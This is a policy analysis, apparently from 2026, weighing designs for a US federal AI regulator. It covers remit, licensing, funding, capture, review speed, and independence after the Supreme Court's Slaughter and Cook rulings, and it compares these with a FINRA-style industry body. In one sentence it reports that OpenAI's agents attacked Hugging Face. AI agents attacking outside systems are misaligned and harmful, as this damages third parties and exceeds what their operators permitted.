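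Public accountability is partly a matter of principle. Wheeler, in *The empty national AI policy framework*, asks whether democratic institutions or the people who hold AI's power will write its rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* accepts that developers' expertise should inform federal rules but says government must have the final say. Public ownership alone doesn't make a body open, however. Budd wrote his letter because of reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings. A statute would have to require the agency to publish its findings.

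The premises therefore support a public body with a strong testing staff and general rules. They don't settle whether it should be new, whether it should license models, or whether it should regulate anything besides severe risks.

### Earlier proposals

Andrew Tutt's article *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) gave the idea its best-known name. Tutt argued that lawsuits and criminal law would handle complex algorithms poorly, because victims would struggle to show what had gone wrong and who was responsible. The agency he proposed would begin by classifying algorithms and setting standards for them. It could require approval before sale for the most dangerous ones, as the FDA does for medicines.

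Sam Altman brought the proposal to a much larger audience in May 2023, when he told a Senate subcommittee that he favoured creating an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of companies that broke safety standards. IBM's witness at the same hearing preferred relying on existing regulators. Senator Dick Durbin called it "historic" that companies were asking for regulation, but Thierer and Chilson found the hearing uncomfortably chummy.

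That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework centred on an independent oversight body. Developers of advanced general-purpose models would have to register with it and obtain a licence, granted on condition that they test models before release and report incidents. The body could audit companies, and its staff would have to follow conflict-of-interest rules.

Other senators began with proposals to regulate social media and online markets. Michael Bennet proposed a five-member Federal Digital Platform Commission in 2022 and reintroduced the bill in 2023 with language covering AI. Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham introduced a rival bill that July for a commission to license the largest platforms, but neither proposal became law.

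*A Research Agenda to Inform Policy Design for a New Digital Regulator* (Lenhart and Ramzanali, 2026) reports that there were more than 20 proposals and analyses of this kind by early 2026. Lenhart and Ramzanali wrote it after a meeting of people behind many of the proposals. It leaves open whether the agency should have several commissioners or one director, how to fund it and whether it should issue licences, so supporters of an agency had not yet agreed on its design.

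### Three plans from 2026

In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) proposes the most compact design. He wants five members, including a chair, because he thinks a group brings more perspectives and deliberates more than a single head. The commission could investigate companies, demand periodic reports, write rules and impose civil penalties, and courts could review its decisions. It would report on the risks within 90 days of its creation, possibly with a classified version.

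Sunstein would also let the commission issue emergency rules and orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. The Administrative Procedure Act already lets an agency skip the usual steps for good cause, but he thinks Congress should grant the emergency power explicitly. He labels two powers "not clear", licensing and making AI companies fund the commission. He would prefer an independent body but doubts that Congress can still create one. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, rejects an agency for that reason.

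Ramzanali and Lenhart want an agency with a much wider job, enforcing rules on market competition and the protection of personal data as well as on safety testing and transparency. They argue that Congress has regulated technology one scandal at a time. In 1988, for example, after a reporter obtained a Supreme Court nominee's video rental records, it passed a law that protected such records but not most other personal data. They compare such laws to quick fixes in software that make every later change harder. They think a statute covering only frontier models would be another quick fix, because developers train models on data that nobody properly regulates and reach customers through search engines and app stores that a few companies control.

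OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes strengthening CAISI instead. Congress would make the office permanent and eventually require it to evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a model. The developer would decide whether to release it, publish the findings and explain its response. CAISI would also certify outside assessors, who would periodically examine things a release test can miss, such as models a company uses only internally and progress towards AI that improves itself.

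| | Sunstein | Ramzanali and Lenhart | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | New five-member commission | New expert agency | Permanent CAISI under a cabinet official |
| Remit | Risks from AI | AI safety, competition and data | Severe risks from frontier models |
| Power over a release | Emergency orders, possibly licences | Testing rules; their research agenda leaves licensing open | Mandatory evaluation, no power to block |
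| Main strength | Can make and enforce binding rules | Can act on the markets behind the models | Builds on staff who already test them |
| Main weakness | Must start from nothing | Must do several large jobs at once | Depends on the developer's decision |

OpenAI's plan is far from what Altman told the Senate in 2023. The company has a respectable reason, which is that an office without proven competence shouldn't begin by refusing permission. It proposes giving CAISI more responsibilities gradually, with money and staff to match. But the plan wouldn't give CAISI the power to block releases even after it had proved itself. OpenAI published the plan in June, before its agents attacked Hugging Face, and had moved towards stricter limits by December.

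Under the blueprint, Congress would also copy the main duties from the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then stop states from regulating the same risks. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes this "reverse federalism" as one of the plan's three main parts. States could no longer set stricter rules for those risks, and the federal office that replaced them could not stop a model.

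### How wide the job should be

An agency limited to catastrophic risk could start sooner and would have a clearer purpose than a wider one. Its staff would look for models that could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and for models that escape human control. A wider agency would have to decide which work to take from existing bodies. The AI Now Institute points out that projects might have to move or agencies might have to work together, either of which would take time.

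The wider jobs can also conflict. Suppose a start-up complains that a large developer won't give it access to a powerful model. Competition officials may want to order the developer to provide access, while safety officials may want fewer customers to have the model. A single agency could settle the argument internally, but it might do so by neglecting one of its jobs.

Giving the agency a broad remit has a good political argument behind it. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that the public won't trust a body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. Blair Levin, a former chief of staff at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), also favours an agency for the whole digital economy. He said in Broadband Breakfast's *New Expert Agency May Be Necessary to Regulate Digital Economy, Say Panelists* (2026) that the government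 was "dumb and stupid" about AI, partly on purpose.

Congress doesn't have to solve all of this in one statute. The agency should begin with dangerous models, which are the most urgent problem and the one existing agencies cover worst. Data protection and competition need laws too, but Congress could give those areas to the Federal Trade Commission or add them to the new agency later. The risk of waiting is that Congress may never pass those laws, as Ramzanali and Lenhart's history of privacy law suggests.

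### A new body or an old one

None of the existing candidates fits well. In a discussion of who might supervise an industry body, Lawfare says the Securities and Exchange Commission lacks the technical expertise and security clearances to judge cyber or biological threats. The Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission have histories of political controversy and established cultures poorly suited to AI. A new agency would avoid these problems, but it would be the hardest option to get through Congress and could take years to build.

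The history of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau suggests that starting an agency is easier than writing its rules. President Obama signed the law creating the bureau in July 2010, and it began work a year later with staff from older regulators. It issued its main mortgage rules in January 2013. An AI agency could start faster by taking over CAISI, but it would probably still need a year or two to write rules that would survive in court.

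The three main bills before Congress put their regulators in the Commerce Department (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). This would let the regulators start work sooner but make them somewhat less independent of the president. Congress could also place the office in Commerce temporarily and set a date in the statute for moving it out. Without a date, the office would probably stay, because the department would have strong reasons to keep it.

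### Licences, standards and missed deadlines

The choice between licences and standards matters most when the evidence is uncertain or the agency is slow, because a model that needs a licence stays off the market until the agency approves it, while one subject only to standards can be released in the meantime. Licensing therefore makes more sense for models that could cause irreversible harm and is excessive for those that are merely unreliable.

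Under a compromise published by Brookings, approved outside auditors would check frontier models against standards from a neutral technical body such as NIST, and a government entity would issue licences. A licence would count as approved a set time after the developer submitted its audit. This rule is based on merger review, in which companies notify the government and may usually go ahead if it doesn't object before a deadline. OpenAI's blueprint would similarly let a developer release its model without penalty if CAISI did not finish in time.

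Automatic release protects companies from a slow agency, but it also gives anyone who opposes reviews a reason to weaken the agency. If a testing office can finish two reviews a month and five developers submit models at the start of the same month, with a 30-day deadline, three models will reach the public without a completed review. A president or Congress that wanted no reviews could cut the staff without changing the law. Such cuts can happen quickly, as the EPA lost nearly 24 percent of its workforce in the year to January 2026.

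If a missed deadline kept the model off the market instead, developers would lose money whenever the agency was understaffed, so they would lobby for the agency to get more staff. That rule would be harsh on start-ups with little cash. A fair compromise would let the agency extend its deadline once, in writing, for a model whose early results showed a specific danger. Other models could go ahead on time.

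### Money and staff

The current American testing budget is tiny for either task. CAISI's $10 million a year came out of $55 million that Congress gave NIST for AI work, according to a House letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The Institute for Progress calculates that a loan of another $10 million from a government technology fund, spread over two years, brings CAISI's funding for fiscal year 2026 to about $15 million. That is $11 million less than what the institute considers the minimum.

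Some members of both parties support more funding for CAISI. FedScoop reported in July that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had proposed $100 million for the office but withdrew the amendment because nobody could say exactly what it needed. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the panel, said she would have voted for the amendment. NIST (2026) lists $17 million more for AI in its plans for the 2027 budget, though that covers more than CAISI.

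Fees from developers could provide steadier funding, but an agency that depends on them may hesitate to offend the companies that pay. The Council on Foreign Relations would keep industry money entirely away from the people who write safety standards and let developers pay for shared testing equipment instead. It cites the example of credit rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers of the securities they rated and lost much of the public's trust in the 2008 crisis. A compulsory levy based on a developer's size would carry less of this risk than a fee for each review, because the developer would owe the same amount whatever the agency decided.

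How the agency sets its fees also affects how fast it works. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has charged reactor companies around $300 for each hour its staff spend on an application. With a fixed levy, an applicant would pay the same however long the review took, and a small developer could plan for it.

Pay may be a harder problem than the total budget. The normal federal scale stops just below $200,000 a year, while an experienced researcher at a frontier developer can earn several times that. OpenAI suggests using the flexible hiring and pay rules that Congress allowed for the federal semiconductor programme, and bringing in industry experts for temporary tours of duty. Tours would attract people who would not accept a civil service salary permanently, but would also put people who expect to return to a developer in charge of judging it. The agency would therefore need rules that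 keep these experts away from their former employers' models and delay their return.

### Capture and the airlines that never flew

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of regulatory capture, the economist George Stigler argued that an industry generally acquires regulation and uses it for its own benefit. Companies want regulation because government can do things for them that they can't do alone, above all keep out new competitors.

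The theory rests on unequal incentives. Suppose a rule is worth $500 million a year to one developer and costs 100 million users the same total, or $5 each. The developer can profitably spend millions lobbying for it, but no user will spend a day fighting over $5, and most will never hear of the rule.

One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airline routes and fares from 1938. To fly between states, an airline needed a certificate from the board and had to show that the public needed its service, which established airlines could dispute. A Senate subcommittee reported in 1975 that the board had received 79 applications to enter the scheduled domestic business between 1950 and 1974 and had granted none. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas, beyond the board's control, often charged about half as much as regulated airlines for trips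 of similar length.

This record is a serious warning about any agency that decides who may enter a market. It is weaker evidence about safety regulation, because the board protected established airlines' business and, for most of its existence, a separate agency certified aircraft as safe. An AI statute can reduce the danger by forbidding the agency to consider whether the country needs another model or whether a newcomer would hurt existing developers. The board's own chairman, the economist Alfred Kahn, began opening the airline market in 1977. Congress removed the board's control of entry the following year, and the board closed at the end of 1984.

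Thierer and Chilson add that an agency for one industry is especially easy to capture, because the agency and the established companies both dislike disruption. This is an argument for Ramzanali and Lenhart's wider agency, since cloud companies, app developers and online shops have different interests and might balance one another. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon operate in several of those markets, so the same companies could become the main lobbyists on every subject.

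Industry can capture AI policy even without an agency. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly that industry influence would produce no regulation, weak regulation or regulation with the wrong priorities. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, by which companies influence what policymakers regard as the problem. Companies can influence a president or a congressional committee this way as easily as an agency commissioner. An agency at least keeps records, and a statute can restrict its staff's conflicts of interest.

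### Whether an agency would be too slow

The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) objects that frontier AI "moves on a different clock" from federal rulemaking. This is often true, but Congress can speed up an agency by setting a deadline. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 gave the FCC six months to write rules opening local telephone markets, and the FCC did so on time. According to Brookings' *Governing the AI transition*, the FCC carried out more than 100 rulemakings and other actions under that law. Telephone companies then fought the main rules in court for years. An AI agency could likewise write its rules on time and then spend much longer defending them in court.

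The FDA's experience shows how more staff and deadlines can speed up reviews. Under a 1992 law, drug companies began paying the agency fees, which it used to hire reviewers, and in return it accepted target times for its decisions. The Government Accountability Office found in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001.

The speed may have reduced safety. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely than other drugs to have safety problems later. The FDA disputed some of their data, but Carpenter's team still found the link after making corrections. Reviewers under pressure may have approved doubtful drugs to meet the deadline, though drugs that took until the last weeks may also have been more difficult cases.

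This record is encouraging for AI oversight because it shows that hiring more reviewers can make an agency much faster. But 14 months is still too long for a model that its developer expects to replace within a year. The FDA also judges trials by methods that scientists have refined for decades, whereas the Council on Foreign Relations says there is no settled science of assessing frontier models.

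In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) doubts that compulsory safety tests before release would work at all, because the risks are so broad, models have so many uses, and the technology changes so fast. He is right that passing a test can't prove a model safe, but a failed test can still give officials a reason to limit access, for example by showing that the model can break into a bank's computer systems. His point about foreign developers is harder to answer, because an American agency can hold American companies to account but cannot stop other countries from building the same capability.

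The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is the usual example of a regulator that is too slow. A utility applied in March 2008 to build two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, and the commission approved them in February 2012. They were the first reactors it had approved for construction since 1978. NuScale submitted its design for a new small reactor at the end of 2016 and received certification in January 2023. The company says it spent more than $500 million on the design and application.

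Much of the long gap in construction had causes outside the NRC. Demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected, interest rates rose, and many projects ran far over budget. The NRC's reviews were also slow, partly because Congress had told the commission to ensure safety but had not told it to give equal attention to the cost of delay. In 2024 Congress ordered the commission to become more efficient. It then finished its safety review of another new design, TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming, in about 18 months.

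An AI agency's statute needs to include both considerations from the start. Sunstein's commission would generally have to weigh costs and benefits when it wrote rules, and Congress could spell out how in a sentence or two. The statute would have to make the commission count the benefits lost while a model is delayed, including its use by people defending computer systems. It would also have to make the commission allow for catastrophes that are unlikely and hard to put a price on, or the commission would always find that the costs of delay outweighed the benefits.

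### When the only regulator is wrong

A single agency's mistake can affect the whole country. If its test misses a danger, the agency may approve several dangerous models in a row, whereas five developers using five different tests wouldn't all miss the same danger.

This objection is weaker than it sounds when one dangerous release is enough to cause a disaster. Suppose five developers each have a dangerous model, and each developer's own test has a 10 percent chance of missing the danger. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one model is released is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. If a single agency uses one test with the same failure rate, and the test either catches all five models or misses all five, the chance of any release is 10 percent. The average number of dangerous releases is 0.5 in both cases, because the agency fails less often but releases all five models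 when it does.

A second reviewer helps in either case. If two independent reviewers must both approve a model and each misses a danger 10 percent of the time, a dangerous model gets past both 1 percent of the time. But if each reviewer wrongly rejects 10 percent of safe models, requiring both approvals raises the share of safe models held back from 10 to 19 percent. And if both reviewers use the same flawed test, the second will catch almost none of the dangers the first missed.

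A single review can go badly wrong, as the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) certification of Boeing's 737 MAX did. The FAA lets aircraft makers' own employees do much of its work of certifying new planes. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA at first delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016. About 45 FAA staff oversaw some 1,500 Boeing employees in the delegation programme. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the employees who answered said they had seen undue pressure.

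While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing gave a flight-control system much more power to push the plane's nose down and let it act on a reading from a single sensor. Key FAA staff did not fully understand the change. The system contributed to crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people.

The FAA had every legal power it needed but lacked staff who knew how the system had changed, so a strong statute would not have been enough. An AI agency could have the same problem if it approved one version of a model and the developer then gave the model new tools or weakened its safeguards. A statute should specify which changes require another test, as OpenAI's blueprint also proposes. The case is also a reason not to let a developer's own employees certify its models, but it doesn't rule out all delegation. Flying became much safer during the decades when the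 FAA relied on company staff, and an outside assessor with no stake in the product would have had less reason to give in to pressure.

Foreign regulators had largely relied on the FAA's approval of the MAX, but after the Ethiopian crash they grounded the plane before the FAA did. China acted on 11 March 2019, the European Union on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March. Britain's AI Security Institute could serve as a similar second reviewer for AI. It examined OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its launch and, as Gadinis notes, found a jailbreak that worked generally and published the result. An American agency could share its tests with the British institute, but it would gain more from letting the institute design its own.

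## Keeping the agency independent when the president can dismiss its heads

Congress probably can no longer stop the president from firing the heads of an AI agency, though it can give the agency experts, money and strong legal powers. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that President Trump could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) who did not share his priorities. The ruling ended a protection that Congress had relied on for 90 years when it created independent agencies.

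### What the Court changed

The FTC's 1914 statute lets the president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", a restriction known as for-cause removal protection. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt fired William Humphrey, a conservative commissioner, without accusing him of any of these things. The case over his firing is called *Humphrey's Executor* because he died before it was decided. In 1935 the Supreme Court ruled for his estate. It reasoned that the FTC's work resembled partly a legislature's and partly a court's, and that the commission held no executive power, so Congress could limit the president's power to remove its members. Congress later created dozens of similar commissions.

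In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two remaining Democrats. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued and won in the trial court. The Supreme Court reversed that judgment in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

Chief Justice John Roberts began his majority opinion with the Constitution's grant of "the executive Power" to a single president. No president can carry out the laws alone, so other officials act for him. Roberts argued that if the president cannot dismiss them, he cannot be responsible for what they do, and voters cannot tell whom to blame. He found support in the debates of the first Congress in 1789 and in a 1926 decision about a postmaster in Oregon.

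Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued for the three dissenters that the Constitution allows Congress to limit removals, and that Congress and presidents of both parties had accepted such limits for well over a century. She thought the elected branches should decide how to balance accountability to the president with other goods, including expertise and impartiality. She warned that presidents could use agencies without removal protections to punish enemies and reward allies. Critics raised the same fear when the Commerce Department shut down Anthropic's models three weeks before the ruling.

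Roberts declined to define executive power fully, but he named three powers that qualify as executive, and an AI regulator would need at least one of them.

| What an AI body might do | Where it stands after *Slaughter* |
|---|---|
| Write rules that bind developers | Executive power, so the president can dismiss its heads |
| Rule in its own proceedings that a developer broke the law, or refuse a licence | The Court named in-house rulings as executive, and a licence refusal is hard to distinguish from them |
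| Sue developers for penalties | Executive power |
| Study models and report to Congress | Possibly not executive, if the body only informs Congress |

Given the last row, Congress could probably place a testing office in the legislative branch, beside the Government Accountability Office. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own functions, and he cited an older case that distinguished powers "of an investigative and informative nature" from the power to sue. The office could examine models and publish warnings without fear of dismissal, but an official whom the president can fire would still have to act on them. The office might also struggle to get access to models. Roberts treated carrying out a law "against private parties" as executive power, so an office that ordered developers to hand over their models might lose its protection from dismissal.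 Relying on congressional subpoenas or developers' voluntary cooperation would be safer.

### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

On the same day, the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) that the president could not immediately remove Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve. Trump had tried to fire her over alleged false statements on mortgage documents. The majority said that she was entitled to an explanation of the evidence and a chance to answer it. It also said that her alleged offence had to show unfitness for the job, and that a president's wish for a "more congenial" replacement was not enough to justify removing her.

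The majority also relied on history to hold that Congress may protect the Fed's governors. The first Congress chartered a national bank in 1791, and a second followed in 1816. Private shareholders chose most of the banks' directors, and the president appointed only five of the second bank's 25. Roberts inferred from this a founding-era principle that politicians should not interfere with monetary policy, and he placed the Fed in that tradition.

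An AI commission would have difficulty claiming the same exception. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that the Court might look for founding-era counterparts when it considers other bodies, and AI regulation has no obvious one. The dangers of AI don't seem to strengthen the claim either. Nuclear reactors warrant at least as much caution as language models, yet Sotomayor listed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the agencies that will probably lose their independence.

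An AI commission would also lack the votes. In *Cook*, Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined the three *Slaughter* dissenters to protect the Fed. The commission would need all five again, or would have to replace any it lost with one of the four *Cook* dissenters. The administration also made the Fed case easier by not disputing that Congress could protect the governors. It would have no reason to concede that for an AI regulator.

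Brookings' *Fed independence after Trump v. Cook* finds the historical argument thin and concludes that a majority of justices really made a policy judgement that political control of interest rates would do unacceptable damage. Justices who thought that way might one day make a similar judgement about catastrophic risks from AI. But Congress would be unwise to rest a safety statute on that hope, because the agency might lose its independence in its first serious dispute with a president.

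Congress also cannot simply give the job to the Fed. In a footnote, Roberts said that the Court was not endorsing new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". Deciding whether a model can help build a biological weapon has nothing to do with monetary policy. Brookings notes that nobody knows whether adding such a power would endanger the governors' existing protection from dismissal.

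Even the Fed is protected only against dismissal. Good Authority's *SCOTUS stays Cook slaughter* points out that presidents have other ways to pressure it. In late 2025 the Justice Department opened a criminal investigation into whether Fed chair Jerome Powell had lied to Congress about a building renovation. It dropped the case in April 2026, reportedly because a Republican senator refused to advance Kevin Warsh's nomination to the Fed until it did, so the senator's vote gave the Fed some help that its removal clause could not.

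### Which parts of independence remain

That episode shows that an agency's independence depends on more than its heads' job security. *Slaughter* removed that security directly and weakened several other sources of independence.

| Part | How it protects the agency | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Tenure | Members can oppose the president and keep their jobs | Almost nothing, if they hold executive power |
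| Funding | The agency can pay staff without asking for money each year | Congress can still provide it, but the president's appointees control how the agency uses it |
| Expertise | Qualified people judge the evidence | Congress can still ask for qualifications, but the president can dismiss a qualified member |
| Partisan balance | Members of the other party see the evidence and can object | Limits on seats per party remain, but the president can empty the minority's seats |
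| Procedure | Officials must follow set steps, and courts can check | Intact |
| Publicity | Outsiders can compare a decision with its evidence | Intact, if the statute requires publication |

Partisan balance has already failed. The FTC's statute still reserves seats for the minority party, but Trump fired the Democrats who held them. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that he also fired Democrats from other commissions, including those that protect people from job discrimination and unsafe products. The president also nominates people for the minority's seats. By custom he takes names from the other party's Senate leaders, but he can leave the seats vacant.

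The agency's expertise depends more on its staff than on its commissioners, and the staff's legal protection from dismissal is uncertain. Civil service law normally protects them from arbitrary dismissal, but it makes an exception for jobs that involve making or advising on policy. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority in *Slaughter*, noted that a 2026 rule had moved tens of thousands more positions into that exception. The exception might cover an evaluator who recommends delaying a model. Congress could reduce the risk by stating in the statute that testing a model and reporting the result is not policy work. Even that might not hold, because the Court has not said how far its reasoning applies to employees below the heads of agencies.

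The White House can also influence the drafting of rules even when rulemaking procedures remain intact. For decades, the White House budget office has reviewed major rules from executive agencies before they take effect. Trump extended that review to many independent agencies in 2025, more than a year before *Slaughter*. An AI commission could therefore follow every public step of rulemaking and still publish a rule that White House staff had weakened.

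A president will often get his way without firing anyone. *A President Unbound* quotes a 1988 opinion in which Chief Justice William Rehnquist, a conservative, called the power to remove commissioners at will a "coercive influence" on them. Suppose a commissioner thinks that a model from a developer close to the president needs another month of testing. She knows that Slaughter was fired, so she votes to release it. Nobody can find evidence of pressure, because the president never contacted her.

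### What the remaining safeguards can do

Congress can still require Senate confirmation for the agency's heads, which lets senators reject a candidate who knows nothing about AI or has financial ties to a developer. It also gives them bargaining power, as the Powell investigation showed. But the Senate has no say when the president dismisses someone it has confirmed. For an office with a single head, the president can also often install an acting official for months. Confirmation is a stronger check when the other party controls the Senate, but if senators refused to confirm anyone, the agency would have no leaders.

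Funding the agency through fees on developers would stop Congress or the president from closing it by leaving it out of the budget, but would not force the agency's head to spend the money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its funds from the Federal Reserve, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 2024. But the Court had ruled in 2020 that the president could dismiss the bureau's director at will, and in February 2025 the acting director told the Fed that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter.

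After *Slaughter*, protected funding also has a new drawback. Gorsuch considers control of spending the most notable tool Congress has left for influencing how a president uses delegated power. If Congress gives a presidentially controlled AI agency its own income, it gives up that tool and makes the agency more independent of Congress. As a compromise, Congress could guarantee money for testing and fund enforcement by yearly vote.

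A duty to publish reasons makes favouritism harder to hide. If the agency blocks one developer's model and allows a rival's, it has to explain the difference, and a court can reject an explanation that the evidence doesn't support. The Supreme Court did this to a member of the president's own cabinet in 2019, when it rejected the Commerce Secretary's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the record showed that officials had contrived it. But officials can learn to prepare a better record. The duty also works poorly against leniency, since courts rarely review an agency's decision not to act against a company.

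Sunstein suggests that a president could publicly promise to respect for-cause protection for an AI commission's members, and thinks the promise could matter even though no court would enforce it. Gorsuch's opinion provides some evidence for this. The statute governing the SEC never contained a removal clause, yet for decades Washington treated the agency's members as if it did. But the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) counts dozens of officials whom Trump dismissed from commissions despite written protections, and a president willing to ignore a statute would be unlikely to feel bound by a predecessor's promise.

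A promise would be more useful if it were specific, because the public could tell exactly when the president had broken it. He could adopt the standard from *Cook* and promise to give a commissioner the evidence against her, a deadline and a chance to reply before dismissing her.

### A commission that cannot act

Voting rules seem more promising because courts can enforce them. The Congressional Research Service proposes quorum and supermajority rules as ways for Congress to limit one party's control. A quorum rule sets how many members must take part before a commission can act, and a supermajority rule requires more than a bare majority of votes. The Service warns that these rules could make an agency slow or unable to act.

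Suppose an AI commission has five members, three of them from the president's party, and needs four members for a quorum and four votes to act. The president's party then needs at least one minority vote to block a rival's model. If the president responds by dismissing both minority members, the three who remain are one short of a quorum, and the commission cannot act.

The table compares this with an ordinary rule that requires a quorum of three and three votes.

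| Members left (president's party + minority) | Three votes needed | Four votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 + 2 | The president's party can act alone | It needs one of two minority votes |
| 3 + 1 | The president's party can act alone | It needs the only minority vote |
| 3 + 0 | The president's party can act alone | Nobody can act |

The four-vote rule prevents one party from issuing orders alone, but it also lets the president end regulation by dismissing two members. No other voting threshold avoids both problems. Let *m* be the number of members from the president's party and *k* the number of votes needed to act. If *k* is no greater than *m*, the president's party can act alone. If *k* is greater than *m*, the president can dismiss everyone else and leave too few members to act. Congress therefore has to choose which risk to accept.

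Both dangers have arisen at existing agencies. After Trump fired a Democratic member of the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, the board had two members, one short of its quorum, and could not decide cases for most of the year. A supermajority requirement can also paralyze an agency without any dismissals. The Federal Election Commission has six seats, of which no more than three can go to one party. It needs four votes for most important decisions, and its members often split three to three along party lines.

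As with a missed review deadline, the effect of a paralysed commission depends on whether developers may release a model by default. If they may, dismissing the minority members lets every model through. If they need a licence, the same dismissals stop every new model, and developers would press the president to fill the seats. A licensing rule would therefore discourage him from disabling the commission. But it would also let a hostile Senate block every new model by confirming nobody, including a model that could help hospitals defend their computers.

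Congress could limit the damage by using the four-vote rule only for orders against a single developer, where favouritism is most likely. Three members could still adopt general rules, which would apply to the president's friends as well as his critics. Existing rules would stay in force if the commission lost its quorum, and the statute could tell staff to keep testing models and publishing results. This would leave a serious gap, because three members could not stop a model that staff had just found to be dangerous. Allowing three members to issue a short emergency order would close the gap, but it would also let one party act alone for a few weeks.

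### Whether the White House would run it anyway

Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks that such repairs would not make the agency independent. In September, days after Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, Gadinis argued that any new federal AI regulator would answer to the White House. He wrote that someone the president could fire would make the final decision under each of three proposals: a cabinet agency, favoured by Senator Bernie Sanders; an office with power to block releases, favoured by Senator John Thune; and a Treasury plan for an industry body that would report to a Treasury official. He would instead rely on a standards board outside government, with independent auditors checking that developers followed its standards.

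Gadinis is right about dismissal, apart from the small exceptions the Court left open. The danger looks larger in Gorsuch's opinion than in Gadinis's account, because a president who controls many agencies can use them together. A company might satisfy one agency's investigators and then face a new rule from a second agency and a prosecution from a third. An AI regulator would give the president one more way to pressure a developer, and a powerful one if the regulator could withhold permission to sell the developer's main product.

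Roberts would see presidential control as a democratic merit. He argued that independent agencies were never free of politics, and that shielding them from the president mostly made them more obedient to Congress. If the president answers for AI safety, voters at least know whom to hold responsible. His argument is a fair reply to anyone who imagines a commission of neutral scientists. Gorsuch notes that Humphrey himself got his FTC seat mainly through party loyalty. But voters can't judge decisions that officials make in private, as they did in June, so anyone who favors presidential control for this reason should also want the agency to publish its tests and reasons.

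Another reply is that a president who can fire officials still can't make their decisions lawful. If he wants an AI commission to block a company he dislikes, he needs commissioners who will vote to do so, evidence they can publish and reasons that will hold up in court. He may have to fire people publicly and find replacements whom the Senate will confirm. In June, by contrast, the commerce secretary shut down Anthropic's models with one private letter. The White House had that power without an AI agency, so refusing to create one would not keep the president out of these decisions.

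Still, creating a large new power with only a weak check on it can be worse than not creating it. The agency would give the president legal authority he now lacks, such as the ability to refuse a licence, and Congress might never get it back. Gorsuch calls this a ratchet, because Congress can grant a power with a simple majority but needs two-thirds of both houses to withdraw it if the president vetoes the bill.

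If the agency's power to block models expired after five years, a president who wanted to keep it would have to persuade Congress to renew it. The agency's testing and publication duties could be permanent, because they are harder to abuse. But a president who opposed regulation could veto the renewal, so the power to block models might expire just when models had become more dangerous.

Congress should also decide in advance what happens if it protects the commissioners from dismissal and a court strikes that protection down. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that *Slaughter* left open whether the rest of the FTC's statute could stand without its removal clause. In earlier cases the Court struck only the removal clause and left the agency's other powers in place. If it did that here, the president would gain control of all the powers that Congress had given the commission because it was independent.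 A fallback clause could prevent this by stating that if the commissioners lose their protection, the commission loses its power to refuse a licence but must still test models and publish its findings.

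## Choosing an industry body under government supervision

An industry body supervised by the government has new appeal because the president, who can dismiss federal commissioners, may not be able to dismiss the directors of a private organization. Congress has long used this arrangement for stockbrokers. In the summer of 2026, Google, the head of its AI laboratory and the Treasury secretary all backed some version of it for frontier AI.

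### How FINRA works

Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join FINRA, a private non-profit organization. FINRA covers more than 3,000 firms and 630,000 registered brokers and is funded by members' fees, according to 张 in *Meta扎克伯格曾私下致电特朗普*. It also collects fines, but its report on its March board meeting says it accounts for them separately from its operating budget and restricts how it spends them (FINRA 2026). Without these rules, FINRA could make up for a budget shortfall by fining more firms.

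FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026) describes a board of 22 to 25 governors. The chief executive has one seat, the industry has ten and members of the public have the rest. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors in separate contests for small, mid-size and large firms, which stops a few giant firms from filling every seat. The board appoints everyone else, including the public governors. There are now 12 public governors, so the board has 23 members and needs 12 votes for a majority. If the industry governors and the chief executive vote together, they need only one public governor's vote.

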